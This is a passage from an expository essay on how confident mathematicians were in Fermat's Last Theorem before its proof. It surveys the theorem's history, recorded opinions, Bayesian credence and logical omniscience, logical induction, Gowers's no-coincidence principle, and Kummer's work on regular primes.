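# Confidence in a Theorem Before Its Proof: The Case of Fermat's Last Theorem

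## Fermat's Last Theorem and what was believed about it before 1995

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers x, y and z satisfy the equation

x^n + y^n = z^n

when the exponent n is an integer greater than 2. For n = 2 there are infinitely many solutions, such as 3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2. Pierre de Fermat, a French judge who did mathematics in his spare time, wrote the claim in the margin of a book in about 1637. The British mathematician Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994 and published it in 1995. For the three and a half centuries in between, the statement was a conjecture: people put it forward as true and nobody could prove it. Many mathematicians believed it all the same. Whether they had good reason to, and how sure they should have been, are questions about evidence in a subject that officially accepts only proof.

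The name is a little misleading. Fermat made other claims after this one, and PrimePages' *Fermat's last theorem* explains that it was "last" only because all his other marginal claims were proved or refuted first. Everyone also called it a theorem although no proof existed, as the number theorist Paulo Ribenboim (1979) remarked in *13 Lectures on Fermat's Last Theorem*. The word "theorem" in an old text is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the writer thought the claim was true.

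A proof does not have to treat every exponent separately. Suppose the theorem holds for some exponent m, and let n = km be a multiple of m. Any solution of x^n + y^n = z^n is also a solution of

(x^k)^m + (y^k)^m = (z^k)^m,

which has exponent m, and by assumption there are none of those. Now every integer greater than 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime: if it has no odd prime factor it is a power of 2, and the powers of 2 above 2 itself are all multiples of 4. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for n = 4 and for n = 3, 5, 7, 11 and the rest of the odd primes. Fermat left a proof for n = 4. What remained was an infinite list of primes.

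### Chronology

The date of Fermat's marginal note is uncertain. His copy of Diophantus's *Arithmetica*, in which he wrote it, is lost, and the usual date of "about 1637" comes from a twentieth-century history of number theory. MacTutor's *Fermat's last theorem*, a page of the history archive at the University of St Andrews, gives about 1630 instead.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| c. 1637 | Fermat writes the marginal note |
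| 1670 | His son Samuel publishes it |
| 1753 | Leonhard Euler claims proofs for exponents 3 and 4 in a letter |
| 1770 | Euler publishes a proof for exponent 3, with a gap that others later fill |
| 1819 | Sophie Germain sends Carl Friedrich Gauss a plan of attack on the general case |
| 1825 | Peter Lejeune Dirichlet and Adrien-Marie Legendre prove exponent 5 |
| 1839 | Gabriel Lamé proves exponent 7 |
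| 1847 | Lamé announces a general proof, which fails; Ernst Kummer proves the theorem for a large class of primes |
| 1857 | Kummer's results cover all exponents below 100 |
| 1908 | The Göttingen Royal Society of Sciences announces the Wolfskehl Prize |
| 1929 | Harry Vandiver's calculations extend the range to 269 |
| 1954 | Vandiver, Emma Lehmer and Derrick Lehmer pass 2,500 with an electronic computer |
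| 1955 | Yutaka Taniyama poses the problems that grow into the modularity conjecture, a claim about elliptic curves |
| 1976 | Samuel Wagstaff covers all prime exponents below 125,000 |
| 1983 | Gerd Faltings proves the Mordell conjecture |
| 1986 | Ken Ribet, building on Gerhard Frey, proves that the modularity conjecture implies Fermat's Last Theorem |
| 1993 | Computer checks reach exponent 4,000,000 |
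| 23 June 1993 | Wiles announces a proof in Cambridge |
| 4 December 1993 | Wiles states that one step is incomplete |
| 6 October 1994 | Wiles sends colleagues a new proof, found while working with Richard Taylor |
| 1995 | Wiles publishes |

### Recorded opinions

A comment on an open conjecture may be about whether it is true, whether anyone will prove it, or whether it matters. Most surviving remarks about Fermat's Last Theorem are about whether it matters. Writers who believed it was true usually showed this only in how they framed the task.

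Euler is an exception. In *On the History of Fermat's Last Theorem*, the historian Leo Corry (2007) describes a 1753 letter in which Euler told Christian Goldbach about this "very beautiful" theorem. Euler said that his proofs for exponents 3 and 4 were too different to suggest a general method, but he also thought the equation looked more clearly impossible as the exponent rose. In 1755 he was sure that Fermat had found a general proof. His belief thus rested partly on mathematics and partly on trust in Fermat. That trust was probably misplaced, since few people now think Fermat had a general proof.

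Gauss seems to have thought Fermat's theorem was true, or at least expected it to be, although he is known as the great dissenter because of a letter he wrote to the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers on 21 March 1816. The Paris Academy had offered a prize for a proof, and Gauss replied that the theorem "as an isolated proposition has very little interest for me". He said he could easily write down a multitude of such propositions that nobody could either prove or dispose of. These remarks concern the theorem's value, and later in the letter he imagined a great extension of arithmetic in which it would be one of the less interesting corollaries, which it could be only if it were true. However, in an 1807 piece cited by Ribenboim, Gauss wrote that people often find the theorems of higher arithmetic by induction from examples, and that Fermat apparently found several of his that way.

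The nineteenth-century remarks after Gauss mostly repeat this pattern. Kummer, who did more for the problem than anyone before the twentieth century, called it a curiosity of number theory in 1847. Henry Smith, the Oxford professor who reported on number theory to British scientists from 1859 on, came closer to a forecast. Kummer had devised criteria for proving the theorem at exponents that his main result did not cover, and Smith thought it would probably be difficult to find an exponent where the criteria failed. Unlike most of the opinions on record, Smith's was one that later calculation could have shown to be wrong.

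The prizes offered for work on the theorem give indirect evidence of what people believed about it. In 1849 the Paris Academy invited mathematicians to remove the last difficulties in the subject. In 1908 the Göttingen society offered 100,000 marks, from the estate of the physician and amateur number theorist Paul Wolfskehl, to the first person to prove the theorem. The announcement, which Ribenboim reprints, covers the language of submissions and the division of the money among several claimants but offers nothing for a counterexample, which suggests that whoever drafted it had only a proof in mind. The terms followed Wolfskehl's will, though, so they may reflect his beliefs more than the society's.

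David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the time, spoke in 1900 of the "attempt to prove this impossibility" and described Fermat's Last Theorem as a very special and apparently unimportant problem. Leonard Dickson, the American author of the standard history of number theory, wrote in 1919 that the theorem had no special intrinsic importance and would lose its main attraction if a proof were published. Neither discussed whether it might be false.

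Some mathematicians doubted Fermat's Last Theorem. Ribenboim's book is the most useful source from the last decades before the proof, because he had surveyed the whole literature and consulted many of the people working on the theorem, including Ribet and Barry Mazur. After listing the results "on the optimistic side", he added that "some mathematicians think that there might be a counterexample", but he did not name them. Known bounds already showed that any counterexample would involve numbers with more than a million digits. Ribenboim still did not think it quite safe to say that nobody would ever produce one, and he pointed to an equation between numbers of more than 10^100 digits that is easy to establish.

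Ribenboim advised looking for a proof of the theorem, or of something weaker, rather than for counterexamples. This does not necessarily show that he was confident the theorem was true. A mathematician who gave it only a 60% chance could sensibly offer the same advice, since a search among numbers of that size had little hope of success even if the theorem was false. Ribenboim also knew how little had been proved, and noted in *Recent results on Fermat's last theorem* (1977) that nobody had yet shown that the theorem holds for infinitely many prime exponents.

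A manuscript that circulated at a logic symposium in Rome in 1977 claimed a third possibility, that the theorem could be neither proved nor refuted. The logician Georg Kreisel told Ribenboim that the manuscript was worthless. Ribenboim points out that if the usual axioms for the natural numbers, called Peano arithmetic, can neither prove nor refute Fermat's theorem, then the theorem is true. If it were false, some numbers x, y, z and n would satisfy the equation, and multiplying them out would refute the theorem from the axioms. Doubts about whether anyone could prove the theorem were therefore no reason to think it false.

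By 1991 the reasons for belief had changed. Mazur, a number theorist at Harvard, wrote that year that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from some of the most central conjectures in the subject, and that it made an unusually interesting "test" for them. His remark relies on Ribet's result of 1986. Calling the theorem a test allowed for a counterexample, but a counterexample would now have disproved at least one of those conjectures as well as Fermat's claim.

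All of these people wrote before they knew the answer. Much of what one reads about the years from 1986 to 1993 is recollection, which is less reliable. After 1995, people who had always been sure of the theorem had more reason to say so than people who had privately doubted it. Corry reports that experts of the time regarded a proof of the modularity conjecture as out of reach, but someone could think that and still be quite certain that the conjecture was true. He also reports that Wiles had not believed the statement that Ribet proved in 1986, on which the conjecture's link to Fermat depended, until Ribet proved it. This report is easier to believe because it presumably goes back to Wiles, who had nothing to gain by it. It shows a leading specialist guessing wrong about a conjecture close to his own field.

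Older anecdotes are less reliable. Hilbert supposedly said that he alone could solve Fermat's problem but would not kill the goose that laid the golden eggs, meaning the interest on the Wolfskehl money. The remark is missing from the 1912 edition of the booklet usually cited for it but appears in the 1965 edition, published more than twenty years after Hilbert's death. Singh, in *The Whole Story*, retells the legend that Wolfskehl was about to kill himself; in the usual version, Fermat's problem saved him. The mathematician Klaus Barner looked into Wolfskehl's life in 1997 and found multiple sclerosis, a miserable late marriage and a lasting love of number theory, but no evidence of such a rescue.

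### How much attention the problem received

Singh, whose book and television film made the story famous, suggests that the wish to prove Fermat's Last Theorem inspired much of the progress of number theory. If so, mathematicians failed to find a counterexample despite three centuries of concentrated effort. Corry argues that they never made such an effort. He repeated this argument in a published summary, *On the history of Fermat's last theorem* (2010).

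His evidence is mostly what mathematicians worked on. Kummer, the usual example of a mathematician whom Fermat's problem drove to great discoveries, published two fairly short papers applying his new theory to it. But between 1844 and 1859 he published a long series of substantial papers on the higher reciprocity laws, which he called the central task of number theory. Hilbert mentioned Fermat's problem in the introduction to his Paris address of 1900 but left it off his list, which has six items from number theory. Edmund Landau, who answered the letters that the Wolfskehl Prize brought to Göttingen, surveyed open questions in number theory in 1912 and 1925 without mentioning the problem. The second survey was for a lay audience, for whom Fermat's problem would have been ideal.

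Dickson's history lists about 240 publications on the subject after Kummer. Most are one to three pages long, many are by people about whom little else is known, and several of the great number theorists of the period, such as Richard Dedekind and Leopold Kronecker, do not appear. The prize attracted some serious mathematicians for a few years, along with more than a thousand false proofs between 1908 and 1912. Corry counts three people in the problem's whole history who spent a considerable part of their working lives on it: Germain, Vandiver and Wiles.

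Corry himself raises the obvious objection that mathematicians do not publish their failures. Many good ones may have tried hard, got nowhere and kept quiet, or seen at once how difficult the problem was and turned to something else. He concedes that this is hard to refute and may well be true of some of them, but thinks the positive evidence of indifference is strong enough to support his account. That seems right for the published record, but the amount of private effort remains unknown.

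Corry's correction weakens the evidence both for and against the theorem. If few people looked for a counterexample, the fact that none had turned up supported the theorem less than "350 years" suggests. The lack of a proof was also a weaker sign that something was wrong with the theorem.

### Credence, calibration and Bayes' rule

None of the opinions above is stated as a credence, which is a degree of belief written as a probability from 0 to 1. Ribenboim's remarks in 1979 are about as consistent with a credence of 0.8 in the theorem as with one of 0.98. The difference is large, because someone would expect to be wrong in one of five such cases at 0.8 and in one of fifty at 0.98.

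A person is well calibrated if about 90% of the statements to which they give a credence of 0.9 turn out true, and likewise for other credences. A single theorem cannot show whether anyone was well calibrated. Someone who gave Fermat's Last Theorem a credence of 0.6 in 1990 and someone who gave it 0.999 both leaned the right way, and one would need their credences on many other conjectures to tell who had better judgement.

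Evidence ought to move a credence, and Bayes' rule fixes by how much. It is simplest with odds. A credence of p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 0.8 is the same as 4 to 1. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where

likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the statement is true) / (probability of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose a mathematician puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favor of the theorem before considering that nobody has found a counterexample. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the theorem is true, the probability of finding no counterexample is 1. If it is false, and the search has been thorough enough to have had an even chance of finding a counterexample by now, the probability of finding none is 0.5. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.5 = 2, and the odds rise to 8 to 1, a credence of about 0.89. Now suppose, with Corry's history in mind,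 that hardly anyone has looked, or that any counterexample involves numbers too large to reach, so that the chance of having found one if the theorem is false is only 5%. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and the credence rises only from 0.80 to 0.81.

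## What probability means for a statement that is already true or false

Taken strictly, a credence of 0.95 in Fermat's Last Theorem breaks the rules of probability, even though it sounds like a modest opinion. The theorem is a fixed arithmetical fact, as true in 1990 as it is now.

1. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the standard axioms of mathematics. Wiles's proof revealed this but did not bring it about.
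2. If a statement A implies a statement B, the probability of B must be at least as high as that of A. B holds in every case where A holds and perhaps in some others, so Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A), which cannot be less than Pr(A).
3. A mathematician in 1990 was certain of the axioms, or close to it.
4. The same mathematician should therefore have been at least as certain of the theorem.

If the theorem had been false, the axioms would have implied a counterexample, and by the same reasoning the only permissible credence would have been 0. A credence of 0.95 is therefore wrong whether the theorem is true or false.

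The philosopher David Corfield points out in *Bayesianism in Mathematics* (2001) that the rule in step 2 demands a great deal even of someone who doubts the axioms. A person who gives only 0.5 to the consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, must still give at least 0.5 to every statement of Fermat's kind that ZFC proves, including those nobody has thought of yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a smaller example. If the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a provable statement follows from any premise. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

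Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. This assumption also stops Bayes' rule from working in mathematics, because the likelihood ratio contains the probability of the evidence if the theorem is false. An omniscient reasoner assigns probability 0 to a true theorem being false, so calculating this conditional probability involves dividing by zero. Mathematicians nevertheless reason sensibly about what would follow if a true theorem were false. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, they say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular.

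The usual defense of the probability rules is the Dutch book argument: a person whose betting odds break the rules will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a mathematician in 1990 would buy or sell, for 95 cents, a ticket worth $1 if Fermat's theorem is true. Because the theorem is true, anyone who sold the ticket at that price was bound to lose 5 cents. But a bookmaker could plan on this profit only by knowing that the theorem was true, and nobody knew it then. The philosopher Ellery Eells made this objection in 1990. Corfield adds that people also lose bets on physics or the date of an election to opponents who know more, and this does not make them irrational.

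### Reasoners who have not done the calculation

The statistician I. J. Good saw the difficulty in 1950 and proposed weaker probability rules that a reasoner with limited powers could satisfy. Ian Hacking took a similar view in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), which Corfield summarizes. Hacking allows a person to give a statement a credence above 0 until they know it is false. In his strict sense of knowledge, someone can know p, know that p implies q, and know the rule for inferring q, yet not know q because they have never made the inference. Step 2 of the argument then applies to people only once they have seen that A implies B. Nobody in 1990 had seen that the axioms imply Fermat's Last Theorem, so a credence of 0.95 in it did not violate these rules.

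Hacking's rule may allow too much. A person who is unsure whether 91 is prime may give that a probability of 0.6 until they notice that 7 × 13 = 91, which takes a few seconds. Hacking answered that a separate principle covers laziness. People should act so as to gain the most on average, and a little multiplication before a bet is easy and useful. Corfield points out that we need this principle anyway, since even logical omniscience does not require a person to look down before betting on the color of their own socks.

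That seems right as advice about when to think. It does not help much with Fermat, because the weakened rule permits a credence of either 0.95 or 0.05 in an unproved theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise object that all proposals that suspend the rule until somebody proves the implication leave open what the probabilities should be before then.

In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed a way to represent learning an implication. He treated "A implies B" as one more statement, with its own credence, which a reasoner can come to know like any other fact. For example, suppose that in 1985 a number theorist gave the modularity conjecture a credence of 0.9 and Fermat's Last Theorem 0.8 (the numbers are invented). These figures were compatible as long as she did not know that the conjecture implied the theorem. Once Ribet proved this implication in 1986, they were incompatible, because the theorem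 had to be at least as probable as the conjecture. This requirement does not determine whether she should raise the lower figure or reduce the higher one. Garber's reasoner must also be perfect at the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", which no real person can be once the formulas are long enough.

Haim Gaifman suggested in 2004 that a reasoner's credences need to satisfy the probability rules only over the limited set of statements and deductions the reasoner is currently using. The drawback is that credences then depend on that set, so someone who thinks of one more lemma may have to revise a credence even though nothing outside their head has changed.

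James Franklin, a mathematician and philosopher in Sydney, has a less personal view of probability. In *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, Franklin (2020) holds that evidence supports a conclusion to a fixed degree as a matter of logic, whether or not anyone can put a number on it. He answers the omniscience argument by saying that two statements can stand in more than one logical relation. Before the Greeks developed deductive geometry, a person could argue that all equilateral triangles measured so far had equal angles, that this triangle was equilateral, and that it therefore had equal angles. That argument was still a good one after later geometers found that the second premise alone proves the conclusion.

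The example is convincing, but it does not justify the number 0.95. Franklin writes the degree of support as Pr(h | e), the probability of hypothesis h given evidence e, and has it obey the usual axioms. Those axioms require Pr(h | e) to be 1 whenever e implies h, so the same function cannot also represent a weaker relation between the two statements. Franklin explains why evidence for a theorem remains evidence, but not how the theorem's probability given that evidence can be less than 1.

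### Logical induction

Garrabrant and his colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, constructed credences that can lie between 0 and 1 for provable statements. They kept the Dutch book argument but set it in a market and allowed only bookmakers whose strategies a computer could work out in a reasonable time.

1. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in a formal language. If it prices Fermat's Last Theorem at 95 cents, it will buy or sell at that price a share worth $1 if the theorem is true. The price is its credence.
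2. A slow but reliable theorem-prover adds to a public list of proved statements each day.
3. Traders, which are computer programs, look at the prices so far and place orders. The time a trader may take on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, without sudden jumps.
4. Each day one values a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the list does not yet rule out by simple logic.
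5. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all these assignments, its possible losses stay within some fixed limit and its possible gains do not.

The logical induction criterion is that no trader of this kind exploits the market. A reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose, for example, that the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the theorem-prover lists the statement, the trader may be down 50 cents for each day, a finite total. From then on, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

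Traders can also profit from statements that nobody has settled. The number theorist above prices the modularity conjecture at 90 cents and Fermat's theorem at 80 cents. Once Ribet's result is on the list, a trader can sell a share of the conjecture, buy a share of the theorem and keep the 10-cent difference. If the conjecture is true, so is the theorem, and the two $1 payments cancel. If the conjecture is false, the trader owes nothing and may collect $1. Repeating this trade daily would make unlimited money without risk, so a logical inductor must eventually eliminate this gap, even while both statements are unproved.

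Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Roughly, the continuity condition guarantees that for any trader there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. Their algorithm merges more and more traders into one, and each day it looks for such prices for the merged trader.

The criterion implies that if no fast method predicts the digits of π, a logical inductor gives about 10% probability to the claim that the nth digit is a 7, for large n. A logical inductor also learns to assign high probability to statements that fit a pattern well before it can prove each one. For example, the claims that Fermat's equation has no solutions for exponents 3, 4, 5 and so on are easy to write down, and each is provable, so the price of the nth claim on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

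Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a good reasoner's credence in a universal claim should approach 1 as it sees more and more of the instances. No computable method can do this and also be logically consistent in the limit, and logical inductors do not do it. If the axioms cannot settle a universal claim, a logical inductor may become nearly certain of each new case without ever becoming nearly certain of the claim itself.

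Logical induction is little help in judging what anyone should have thought in 1990, because its guarantees concern the long run. Replacing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary ones leaves it a logical inductor, so a reasoner that priced Fermat's Last Theorem at one cent every day until Wiles published could meet the criterion. "Logical Induction" opens with the question of how much Yitang Zhang's bound on the gaps between primes should raise confidence that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but the criterion supplies no figure. The paper describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Still, the result answers the argument this section began with, because it shows that a reasoner can meet a demanding standard of rational betting while holding intermediate credences in provable statements.

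### Gowers on reasons

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) observed in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that his colleagues have to judge how likely statements are to be true in order to choose what to work on. He asked what these judgments could be about.

His simplest case is a number with no randomness in it. He took the five digits of 2^1200 beginning at the 201st and added the number they form to 1,000,000. Before looking at the digits, he gave the result a 7% chance of being prime, since about 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime. (Near a large number N, roughly one number in ln N is prime, and ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8.) The digits were 06441, and 1,006,441 is prime.

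Although the number had been prime all along, Gowers can give it a 7% probability of being prime by treating his recipe as one of a large class. He could just as well have started at the 130th digit, or used digits of √2, and about 7% of such recipes yield primes. Doing the calculation is like lifting one's hand from a coin that has already landed. Some recipes do not belong to the class. The last five digits of 2^1200 would have guaranteed an even number, and five consecutive digits of 1/7 can produce only six different results, none of them prime. The 7% therefore depends on judging that nothing about the recipe affects whether the result is prime.

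Fermat's Last Theorem does not belong to such an obvious group of similar statements. For cases like it, Gowers relies on what he calls the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. His main example is the belief that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in it as often as it would in random digits. When he wrote, nobody could prove even that the digits of π do not eventually become all 0s and 1s. But if the 7s ran out, that would be an outrageous coincidence, so there would have to be a reason. It is hard to imagine what would connect π to the number 10 in this way. The effects of such reasons also tend to appear early, and 62.8 trillion digits had shown no pattern. For Gowers, being confident that π is normal means being confident that no such reason exists.

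Gowers's no-miracle principle also covers surprises that have no natural probability. Suppose that every problem whose answers are quick to check were also quick to solve (P = NP). Then, because we can multiply two primes quickly, we could also recover them quickly from their product. Gowers would expect an explanation for that, even though "coincidence" is the wrong word for it.

The general argument is that a miracle would have to occur for the statement to be false, that miracles have reasons, and that there is probably no reason of the kind required. In Fermat's case, the miracle would be two large nth powers adding up to exactly a third, and the reason might be an algebraic identity that forced them to. But whether such a reason exists is as fixed as whether the theorem is true, so "probably" needs explaining again. Gowers sees this and returns to classes, arguing that only a small share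 of the imaginable miracles of a given sort have an explanation and therefore happen.

Which sort, though? This is the reference-class objection. Any statement belongs to many classes, and the shares differ. Consider

e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925…

Someone who sees e^(π√163) only as one of many numbers built from e, π and a square root would think it absurdly unlikely to lie within a million-millionth of a whole number. It does, because it equals a series that begins with the whole numbers 640,320^3 and 744 and continues with terms that are all extremely small. A specialist who knew that 163 has a rare property in algebraic number theory would have been more inclined from the start to suspect that the number was close to a whole number. Gowers accepts that the non-specialist's judgment was reasonable although it was wrong, and that the right class of numbers to compare it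 with depends on what one knows.

In 1990, someone could have put Fermat's Last Theorem in a class with equations that have no known solutions, with the other claims in Fermat's margins, or with consequences of conjectures that experts believed. Each class suggests a different credence. In Gowers's account, classes that reflect more knowledge of the problem are better. This helps, but two well-informed people could still choose different classes.

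It is also unclear what counts as a miracle. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Gowers invents a rival conjecture, in which no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is such a sum but every other even number greater than 2 is. Every case checked so far fits both. He dismisses the rival because it would be false without a miracle, as long as the primes go on behaving as they usually do. He also finds it less natural, since it depends on an arbitrary constant. But he admits that he has no watertight definition of a miracle and finds it mysterious why the principle should hold.

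### A precise version for circuits

Some coincidences are just luck. Six 9s in a row occur within the first thousand digits of π, and Gowers thinks this is surprising, but not enough to need an explanation. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has given a rule of thumb for how many coincidences to expect by chance. Ten binary digits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten should occur, and nobody should look for reasons behind all ten.

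In 2025 the center proposed a version of Gowers's principle exact enough to be true or false. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* deals with reversible circuits. Such a circuit turns a string of 3n zeros and ones into another string of the same length, and never turns two different inputs into the same output. The coincidence in question is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit simply shuffled the strings at random, each of the 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros would have a chance of about 1/2^n of producing such an output. One would expect about 2^n of them to do so. The chance that none did would be about

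(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, the expected number is 1,024, and the chance of none is about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits still have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every digit has it because it turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is always a reason of this kind, and that one can write it down briefly. There should be a fast checking program that reads a circuit together with a hint. For every circuit with the property, some hint of length at most polynomial in the circuit's size makes the program accept. For 99% of random circuits, no hint does. Because the figure is only 99%, the program may accept some circuits that lack the property, just as a good heuristic argument sometimes supports a false conclusion. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever a search problem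 has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Gowers calls that an extraordinary consequence in his discussion of factorization.

Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only circuits. The Alignment Research Center expects that it cannot be proved from the standard axioms, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The center is interested in neural networks. A trained network's good performance is a surprising property of a large computation, so the center hopes it has an explanation.

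### Pólya's patterns

Mathematicians revise their credences without waiting for philosophers to agree on what they are. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya set out the patterns they follow, and most of these come straight from Bayes' rule. Let A be a conjecture and B a consequence of it. Since A implies B, the probability of B if A is true is 1, and the rule becomes

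Pr(A | B) = Pr(A) / (Pr(A) + Pr(B | not A) × Pr(not A)).

Confirming a consequence B of a conjecture A multiplies the odds on A by 1/Pr(B | not A). This factor is never less than 1, so confirming B cannot make A less probable, and it makes A more probable unless B was certain to hold even if A were false. Pólya called this the fundamental inductive pattern. Franklin notes one exception, since no evidence can raise a credence that starts at exactly 0.

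Two more of Pólya's patterns describe how much confirming B supports A. The increase in A's credibility is large if B would be very improbable without A, and small if B was quite probable anyway. If the credence in A starts at 0.5, confirming B raises it to 0.95 when Pr(B | not A) is 0.05, but only to 0.51 when Pr(B | not A) is 0.95.

How strongly a fact supports a conjecture depends on what a person already knows. For example, Goldbach's conjecture implies that 10,000,000 is the sum of two primes, and it is. A beginner who thinks large primes are rare may be impressed by this. Someone who knows how many primes there are below 10,000,000 would expect it whether or not the conjecture is true, and will learn almost nothing from it.

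A logically omniscient reasoner could not make sense of Pr(B | not A) when the conjecture A is true. In Gowers's account, it is the probability that B would still hold if there were some reason why A fails.

In another pattern, based on analogy, A becomes more credible when a similar statement B turns out to be true. Pólya tentatively justified this by suggesting that both might follow from some more general statement H. Suppose H has a probability of 0.2, and that if H is false, A and B each have a probability of 0.5, independently. Before B is proved, the probability of A is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Proving B raises it to (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) / 0.6, or about 0.67. This increase is small, and it disappears if nothing like H connects A and B.

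A conjecture can also gain support when somebody shows that it follows from a broader claim. As Gowers explains, people may have better evidence for the broader claim than they had for the narrow one on its own, since the broader claim makes more predictions, and more exact ones, and has had more chances to fail. A claim can never be more probable than its consequence, so once people see the connection, their credence in the narrow claim has to rise to at least the same level as their credence in the broader one.

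Pólya thought that one could specify only the direction in which a credence moves, and Gowers calls the usual reasoning "pseudo-Bayesian" because mathematicians work with phrases like "extremely likely" in place of numbers. He does put numbers on one example. Mark some points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, with no three lines meeting at one point inside. With one to five points the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Doubling looks like the obvious rule, but a short argument shows that the number of regions cannot grow faster than the fourth power of the number of points, and doubling does. The simplest formula that fits is then a polynomial of degree 4, which predicts 31 regions for six points. From experience with similar problems, Gowers gives a 75% chance that some such exact formula holds, and a chance of 1 in 6 that the answer would be 31 even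 if none did. The answer is 31, which raises the 75% to

(3/4) / (3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4) = 18/19,

or about 95%. For seven points the formula predicts 57, which is also correct, and he puts the chance at something like 199 in 200. Someone who had started at 50% would have reached only 6 in 7 after the first of these checks.

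## What the checked cases showed

By 1993 mathematicians had established Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent up to four million. They did not do this by trying values of x, y and z, which would have been hopeless. Ribenboim cites a bound that Grünert published in 1856: in any solution, x, y and z are all larger than n. To see why, let x be the smallest of the three. Since z is at least y + 1,

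x^n = z^n − y^n ≥ (y + 1)^n − y^n > n·y^(n−1) > n·x^(n−1),

and dividing by x^(n−1) gives x > n. A counterexample with an exponent above four million would therefore involve powers of more than 26 million digits each. Instead, people took one exponent at a time and proved that no x, y and z of any size could work.

### Settling one exponent

For exponent 4, Fermat used a method he called infinite descent. He showed that any solution of x^4 − y^4 = z^2 in positive integers would lead to another with a smaller x, and so on forever. Positive integers cannot decrease forever, so the equation has no such solutions. Fermat's equation for exponent 4 can be rearranged as z^4 − y^4 = x^4, and because x^4 is a square, this equation has no solutions in positive integers either.

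The method that eventually covered most exponents starts from a factorization. Let p be an odd prime and let ζ be a complex number other than 1 with ζ^p = 1. Then

x^p + y^p = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ^2·y)…(x + ζ^(p−1)·y),

and a solution of Fermat's equation would make this product equal to z^p. Among ordinary integers, if two positive numbers share no factor and their product is a pth power, each of them is a pth power. For example, 8 × 27 = 6^3, and 8 and 27 are both cubes. If the same were true of the factors above, each would be a pth power (apart from a divisor of 1, called a unit), which is a severe restriction on x and y.

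This step needs every number in the system to factor into primes in only one way. That is true of the integers, but it can fail once ζ is included, and the first prime for which it fails is 23. Corry (2007), in *Number crunching vs. number theory*, gives a simpler example of such a failure, from the numbers of the form a + b√−5:

21 = 3 × 7 = (4 + √−5)(4 − √−5).

None of these four factors breaks down any further.

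Kummer restored unique factorization by adding "ideal" numbers, which serve as the missing factors without belonging to the system themselves. If p divides none of x, y and z, each factor of x^p + y^p is then the pth power of an ideal number. Kummer had to show that this ideal number is an actual one. Ideal numbers fall into a finite number of classes, h, called the class number, and the actual numbers make up one of these classes. The classes form a group with h members, so if p does not divide h, only the class of actual numbers has a pth power equal to that class. Since each factor is an actual number, the ideal number must be actual too. Kummer then used further results about units to reach a contradiction. When p divides one of x, y and z, he used a form of descent.

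A prime p is called regular if it does not divide its class number, and Kummer proved in 1847 that Fermat's Last Theorem holds for every regular prime exponent. Conrad's *Fermat's Last Theorem for Regular Primes* gives the class number as 1 for every prime up to 19 and 3 for 23, so 23 is regular even though unique factorization fails there. The class number for 37 is 37 itself, so 37 is not regular. *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (Best, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole proof in a form that a computer can check.

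### Kummer's test

Class numbers soon become enormous (for p = 97 the class number is already more than 400 billion), but Kummer found a way to recognize regular primes without calculating them. It uses the Bernoulli numbers, which are the coefficients B_0, B_1, B_2 and so on in

x/(e^x − 1) = B_0 + B_1·x + B_2·x^2/2! + B_3·x^3/3! + …

The odd-numbered Bernoulli numbers after B_1 are all zero. The even-numbered ones begin with 1/6, −1/30, 1/42, −1/30, 5/66 and −691/2730. Kummer proved that a prime p greater than 3 is regular exactly when it divides none of the numerators of B_2, B_4, …, B_(p−3).

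For p = 13 the list ends at B_10. The numerators are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, apart from signs, so 13 is regular. For p = 37 the list runs to B_34 and includes

B_32 = −7,709,321,041,217/510.

The prime 37 fails the test and is irregular, since 7,709,321,041,217 = 37 × 208,360,028,141. Kummer's main proof therefore does not apply to exponent 37, but this does not suggest that Fermat's equation has a solution with that exponent.

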